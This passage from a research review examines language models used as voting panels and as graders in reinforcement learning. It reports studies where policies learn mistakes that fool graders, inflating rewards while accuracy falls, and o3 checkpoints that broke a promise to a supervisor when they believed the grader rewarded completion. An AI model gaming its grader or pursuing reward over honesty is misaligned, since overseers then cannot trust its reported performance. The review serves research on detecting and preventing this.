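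Agreement can't expose an error that every member makes in the same way. Liu calls the rate of such errors the *shared-error floor* and derives a formula for it. Let *M* be the number of members, *a* their average accuracy and *r* their error correlation. Let *s* be the chance that a member who is wrong gives the one popular wrong answer. Then

floor = *s*^*M* × P(all *M* fail)

To calculate the chance that all of them fail, Liu assumes that difficulty varies between problems by just enough to produce the correlation *r*. With *k* = 1/*r* − 1, the chance is the product of

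((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1

With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4, *k* is 1.5. The first two factors, 0.3/1.5 and 1.3/2.5, multiply to 10.4%, which matches the two-model formula. Four such models all fail on 5.0% of problems, compared with 0.16% if they failed independently. The floor is 0.3% if *s* is 0.5, because the wrong answers usually differ, and 3.3% if *s* is 0.9.

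Multiple-choice questions often have several popular wrong answers, so Liu replaces *s*^*M* with a sum of such terms, one for each popular answer. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the simple formula predicts a floor of 41.1% and the revised one predicts 15.5%. The measured floor was 14.3%. Both predictions require labelled questions, which are needed to measure accuracy and error correlation.

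The next table shows what happened when Qwen and the three other models each answered once.

| Test | All four agree | Unanimous answers that are wrong | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% |

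Liu describes the floor as near zero on mathematics, but it is higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The zeros on AIME are based on only 16 unanimous answers. The GPQA floor is low mainly because the four models rarely agreed. They agreed on 26 questions and were wrong on six, although two of those six were grading mistakes. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is therefore the more useful figure for a team that accepts such answers without checking. If the team used consensus as a training reward, these wrong answers would receive the full reward.

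### Controls for strength and settings

The panel might simply contain stronger models than Qwen. The four models scored 70.0% when they voted on AIME 2024. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered the score to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%, so some members contributed more than others.

Liu tried to control for this by comparing mixed panels with panels made of repeated answers from one model. Liu averaged the one-model results over all four models, so both kinds of panel had the same average member accuracy. The mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, where Liu describes the members as about equally strong, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. Mixing therefore has a clear advantage only on AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems.

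Even there, matching the average doesn't remove the effect of strength. If two strong models give the right answer and two weak ones each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins with two votes. The panel then does about as well as its strong members and much better than its average member. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

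The two conditions also differed in their decoding settings. Liu generated the repeated answers at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness, but generated each panel member's single answer at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the most probable next token. Liu reports no comparison with equal settings. In Kohli's test, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 changed the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the task asked for one-word labels, and randomness could reduce accuracy more in a long calculation.

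Some of the scores are suspiciously low. Liu's four models reached 45.8% on MMLU-Pro by voting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, scored 85.0% alone on Chen's sample of the same test. Different questions can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Perhaps the models reached their output limit before finishing, or the grading program failed to recognize many answers. Either problem could distort the comparison between methods and the measured floor. The scores on MATH-500 look normal, but self-consistency already reached 95.2% there, and the panel added only 1.4 points.

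### Why both results can be right

Kohli compares a panel with its best member, while Liu compares a panel with more attempts by one member, which may not be the best. Liu's programming test allows both comparisons to some extent. Programs that behaved alike counted as agreeing, and the panel's choice passed the hidden tests on 90.9% of problems, compared with 93.3% for the best single model. Disagreement was still a useful warning sign. When all four programs behaved alike, 95.2% passed, compared with 52.9% when they didn't.

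Liu's models were at least as correlated as Kohli's. Their average error correlation across families was 0.47, which gives four models 1.66 effective votes. The main difference is probably whether models that fail give the same wrong answer. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. If two of four models are right, the other two will probably give different wrong numbers, and the right answer wins. On a yes-or-no question, the same four models would tie. Kohli's judges had only two wrong labels to choose from, and on 29 of the 51 items that they all got wrong, they all chose the same one.

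Ding's data on repeated answers from a single model fit this explanation. Agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with whether the most common answer was right on AIME, but only 0.30 on GPQA, where each question had four options. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, so the number of options may not explain all of the difference.

The tasks also differ in other ways. Kohli's judges all read the same two sentences and gave a quick verdict, so the same phrase could mislead all of them. Liu's models had to work through a calculation, which can go wrong at many steps. A mathematics problem also has a definite answer, while the most common of 100 human labels is sometimes only one of several reasonable readings. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, though Chen came close by removing the answer options from science questions.

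When answers are easy to compare, a team can get most of the benefit of a full panel without running it for every problem. Liu had two models answer first and used the other two only if those two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. On AIME 2024, the average was 3.2 because the first two models disagreed on 60% of the problems.

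## Training a policy on another model's grades

A peer model grading a fixed set of answers sees each kind of mistake as often as the policy makes it. Using the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning changes those frequencies. Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, and the grader accepts both right answers and one wrong one. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the three accepted attempts more likely and the five rejected ones less likely. The accepted mistake is therefore reinforced as much as the right answers. Over thousands of attempts, training steers the policy toward whatever the grader accepts, even if the policy has no tendency to deceive.

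In the earlier example, the policy has 80% accuracy, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The grader therefore accepts 76% of all answers, and its verifier gain is 14.7 points. If training leaves accuracy at 80% but replaces the policy's mistakes with ones that the grader accepts 90% of the time, the grader will accept 90% of all answers. The reward rises by 14 points and the verifier gain falls to zero, although the policy is no better.

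Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, works out how far the reward can drift from the truth. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a*(1 − *t*)

A policy's graded score can exceed its true accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. A policy that gets 5% of answers wrong can score at most 5 points above its true accuracy, while one that gets 80% wrong can still get an almost perfect score. Training on a model's grades is therefore riskiest on tasks that the policy mostly fails, where it also has the most to learn.

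Researchers call this problem reward hacking or overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 with reward models, which learn to predict a quality score. According to Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training on such a score first improved the answers' true quality and then reduced it, and the problem was less severe with larger reward models. Other teams combined several reward models, so that a policy would have to exploit all of them at once. Zhou cites two studies that found these ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

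### Small policies and frozen graders

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems from GSM8K. Training never changed the graders. Each grader received a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more likely the grader was to answer "yes" than "no". Wang ran twelve combinations of policy and grader, two to four times each, and measured accuracy on 200 other problems.

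The table shows the seven graders that trained the 0.5B policy, which started at 33% accuracy. The second column gives each grader's AUROC on the policy's answers before training. For the last column, Wang first set each grader's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of right answers. If *f*₀ is the false acceptance rate at that mark before training and *f* the rate late in training, then

exploitation = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀)

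A value of 0 means that the grader accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and 1 means that it accepts all of them.

| Grader | AUROC before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68%, 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57%, 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47%, 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 60%, 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
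| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 60%, 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62%, 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59%, 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

Every grader in the table accepted more answers after training, but none made the policy more accurate by the end. With the 3B Qwen grader, for example, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang and an AI assistant examined 220 accepted answers and found that the first error was a faulty plan in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54. These are ordinary mistakes, so a filter for strange text would not have removed them.

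Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, to check whether the method was too weak to teach these policies anything. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the graders was due to their grades. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved with any reward in such a short run. But it still ended at about 32% accuracy with the true answers, so the training method can't explain why it fell to 25%, or to 2%, under some graders.

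### Whether difference or skill protects a grader

Across the twelve combinations, the trained policy exploited the grader less when the grader had started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rank correlation between initial AUROC and final exploitation was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. This interval understates the uncertainty because several combinations share a grader or a policy.

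The 7B Qwen grader was the hardest of the large graders to exploit, even though it comes from the same model family as the policy. Its exploitation was 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the 8B Llama grader and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo-2 grader. If shared training were the main danger, the Qwen grader should have been the easiest to exploit. It also had the best AUROC before training, so its skill probably outweighed any blind spots it shared with the policy.

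Wang's results give no clear evidence that coming from a different family than the policy protects a grader, even when graders of equal skill are compared. The 8B Llama and 3B Qwen graders both started with an AUROC of 0.84, and training exploited the Llama grader less (0.67 against 0.82). But training also exploited the 3B Llama grader less than the 1B OLMo-2 grader (0.83 against 0.99), although both started at 0.76 and neither is related to the policy. Llama models may therefore be harder to exploit whatever the policy's family, and the graders in each pair also differ in size.

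### Mistakes that carry over to other graders

A policy might learn mistakes that exploit only the grader it trained on, in which case a second grader would catch them. Zhou tested this with a 4B Qwen3 model that graded its own answers to GSM8K problems. Training moved the model towards answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou also had the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

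Zhou then gave the policy's answers from before and after training to graders that were not used in that training. The table's last column is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Gap between the two rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65%, 91% | 31 points, 6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59%, 83% | 36 points, 10 points |
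| Qwen3 14B | 57%, 77% | 38 points, 17 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76%, 92% | 21 points, 5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 57% | 27 points, 8 points |

All of the outside graders became worse at judging this policy, so the policy had learned to make mistakes that look right to many models. Zhou's explanation has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's account of why separately written programs fail together. Some wrong answers look more plausible than others to every grader, and training moves the policy towards the most plausible ones. Requiring the Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama graders to agree therefore helps less than it would if their verdicts were independent. After training, all three accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected under independence.

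False acceptances rose less for the graders from other families, by 9 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma, compared with 20 to 25 for the three Qwen graders. But Llama also accepted fewer right answers, about 65% instead of 75%. Its gap ended at 8 points, hardly better than the 6 points for the grader used to train the policy.

Using graders from all three families as the training reward didn't solve the problem. When an answer had to satisfy every grader, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73% during training, and accuracy didn't improve. A 14B Qwen3 grader that wasn't used in this training accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after, a larger rise than after training on the single grader. That grader is related to the policy and to one of the three training graders, so a grader from a fourth family might have done better.

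The effect depends heavily on how often the policy is wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason, it was about 84% accurate, and the grader overstated the policy's accuracy by only 9 points after training. On factual questions that the policy mostly answered correctly, training produced no overstatement. The overstatement also doesn't appear in every run. When a Gemma policy graded itself, it appeared in three of five runs.

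### What a held-out grader can show

A *held-out grader* checks whether training is working, and its judgements are never used as reward. It is less useful the more of the policy's learned mistakes it also accepts. Based on Zhou's figures, the 14B Qwen3 grader's overall acceptance rate would have risen from about 65% to 80%. A team that relied on this grader would probably have concluded that the policy had improved a lot, although the policy's accuracy was still about 20%.

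The Llama grader would have been more useful, because its acceptance rate would have risen only from about 54% to 58% while the training grader's rose by more than 20 points. Such a large difference should make a team suspicious, even though the Llama grader had become poor at judging individual answers. A held-out grader from another family can give a good warning when its scores and the reward diverge. If they rise together, the policy may have improved, or both graders may be accepting the same new mistakes.

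Wang found that fewer mistakes carried over to another grader. Wrong answers that had exploited the weakest Qwen grader barely affected a 3B Llama grader, with exploitation scores of 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Those that had exploited the two stronger Qwen graders partly carried over, with scores from 0.07 to 0.36. Training with a better grader may leave mistakes that are harder for every other grader to detect. Some of the higher scores are too high because Wang's scoring program marked a few correct answers as wrong.

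A held-out grader also loses some of its independence if a team uses it to choose which version of the policy to keep, because choosing the best-scoring version is another search for what the grader accepts, though a much smaller one than training. Zhou showed that selection alone can greatly inflate grades. When a 1.7B model selected its highest-rated program from 16 candidates, the gap between the share it accepted and the share that passed hidden tests was 59 percentage points, up from 20 with one candidate, while the true pass rate hardly changed.

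The safest check is a set of problems with known answers that the team never trains on. Wang's 200 problems give a standard error of about 3.4 points, small enough to detect a fall from 33% to 9% but too large to detect a gain of two points. Where there are no known answers, people would have to check a sample of outputs throughout training, because a false acceptance rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

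### Graders that answer first

Changing how the grader worked helped much more than changing its model family. Zhou first told the 4B Qwen3 grader to recompute each answer independently and to reject it when unsure, but the grader still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, even though the grader could still see the policy's answer.

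This can work because a grader that answers independently and accepts only an exact match will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The 71.9% with the first prompt shows that the grader didn't work independently, even though it was told to.

Zhou also used this kind of grading as the reward, hiding the policy's answer while the grader solved the problem. In three runs, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented exploitation, but the runs were short and the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

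The grader was much stronger than the policy. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which couldn't reason, solved about 20%. On the programming problems, where graders chose among 16 candidates, having the grader write its own answer first reduced an 8B model's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but raised a 1.7B model's from 59 to 64. Most of the smaller model's own programs were wrong, so it was comparing the candidates with bad solutions. Gozel found the same weakness in judges that wrote their own program first. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or research reports.

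### Graders weaker than the policy

A grader that begins as a peer may be weaker than the policy by the end of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen grader. The grader could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The grader judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

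The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the grader's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With true answers as the reward, accuracy reached 77.3%. A team without true answers could not have told from the rising reward when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the grader by turning off its reasoning and shortening its responses, the policy began exploiting it sooner.

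Weakening the grader also changes the gap between its skill and the policy's, so either the grader's skill or the gap could be responsible. Wang compared combinations in which these two factors would have opposite effects. The 3B Qwen grader had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B grader had over the 1.5B policy, but training reached the halfway mark on the exploitation scale 3.5 times sooner with the 3B grader. The grader's skill seems to have mattered more than its lead over the policy. Wang cautions that twelve combinations can't settle the question. Only one of the graders was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did.

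Kenton and colleagues improved the result by adding a critic that argued against each solution before the grader decided. The critic earned reward whenever the grader rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap to training with true answers, and stayed near that level. The critic was the policy itself in a second role, so the gain didn't come from another model's knowledge. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside the policy was no better than no critic. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because an unrestricted critic soon learned to exploit the grader too.

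The grader and the policy were both Gemini models with similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly a weaker grader can stop being useful, but they didn't try a grader from another developer, so it doesn't show whether an equally weak one would stay useful longer.

### Agreement as the reward

A peer can also supply a reward without reading the policy's work, by solving the problem itself. *LLMs as a Jury*, which used agreement between models to select answers, also tried it as a training signal. A Qwen2.5 policy wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. For each problem, Liu kept up to two solutions whose final answer matched a target, and trained the policy on those. The target was the answer that three peers agreed on most, the policy's own most common answer, or the true answer.

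| Target answer | Gain on MATH-500, 1.5B policy | Gain on MATH-500, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' most common answer | 4.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Policy's own most common answer | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |
| True answer | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |

The small policy gained three times as much from the peers' answers as from its own. The 7B policy gained about 81% as much from the peers' answers as from true answers, and about 86% as much from its own majority answers. Liu suggests that a stronger policy's answers are already reliable enough to learn from. The peers' relative skill could explain this pattern, even if using a different model has no benefit in itself. Two of the three peers were 7B models, much larger than the small policy and the same size as the large one.

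These differences may also be partly due to chance, because Liu trained each version only once. On GSM8K, the source of the training problems, the 7B policy gained 5.7 points with the peers' answers but only 1.7 with the true answers. True answers should guide training at least as well as peers' guesses, so single runs probably vary by several points.

Liu's method also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the peers' grading errors than reinforcement learning does. The policy wrote all its solutions before training began, so it had no repeated rounds in which to adjust to those errors. The remaining danger was that the policy and the peers would share a wrong answer. Liu leaves testing with continuing reinforcement learning to future work.

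Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, used reinforcement learning without a separate peer. It was already known that a policy rewarded for matching its own majority answer can earn full reward by being consistently wrong. In their experiments, this kind of training improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later collapsed. To address this, they tried two ways to separate the target from the policy's current answers.

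In the first method, another model rewords each question, and the policy's most common answer to one version becomes the target for the other. In the second method, the targets come from a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. After each training step, the copy moves a small fraction of the way towards the current policy, about 1% at the start and almost nothing by the end. A mistake the policy has just picked up therefore can't immediately become the target for the next step.

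Zhang and colleagues report training curves for two training sets. Training with the slow copy remained stable on both, but rewording the questions prevented collapse on only one. After training on the other set, a 4B Qwen3 policy scored 64% on GSM8K with its own majority answer as the target, 92% with the slow copy, and 85% with true answers. The differences were usually much smaller, and true answers generally gave better results on harder mathematics.

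The slow copy shares the policy's origins and almost all of its knowledge, so it can't correct errors the policy had from the start. Its success shows that training can remain stable without a different model if the target is separate enough from the policy's latest answers. Liu compared peers only with the policy's own majority answer, so it is unknown whether a peer would do better than the slow copy, which is a stronger alternative.

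### Learning to please the grader

Besides teaching a model particular mistakes, training can teach it to pursue what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

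To separate the two, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

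A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of what it had learned about the grader grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The models also sided with the grader more often on coding tasks as training went on. These were intermediate versions, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

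Højmark and colleagues point to signs of the same tendency in models from other developers. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because trying to work out what the grader will reward can help on many tasks, whereas most other learned habits help on only a few. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

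If that is right, choosing a peer from another developer won't remove the tendency, because it comes from a training method that developers share, not from their data. A reward-seeking policy would adapt to what it predicts the peer will reward. A reward-seeking peer might give the verdict it predicts its own graders will approve, which could differ from its best judgement of the work. The claim about the peer is a conjecture, because Højmark and colleagues tested models doing tasks, not models grading another model's work.
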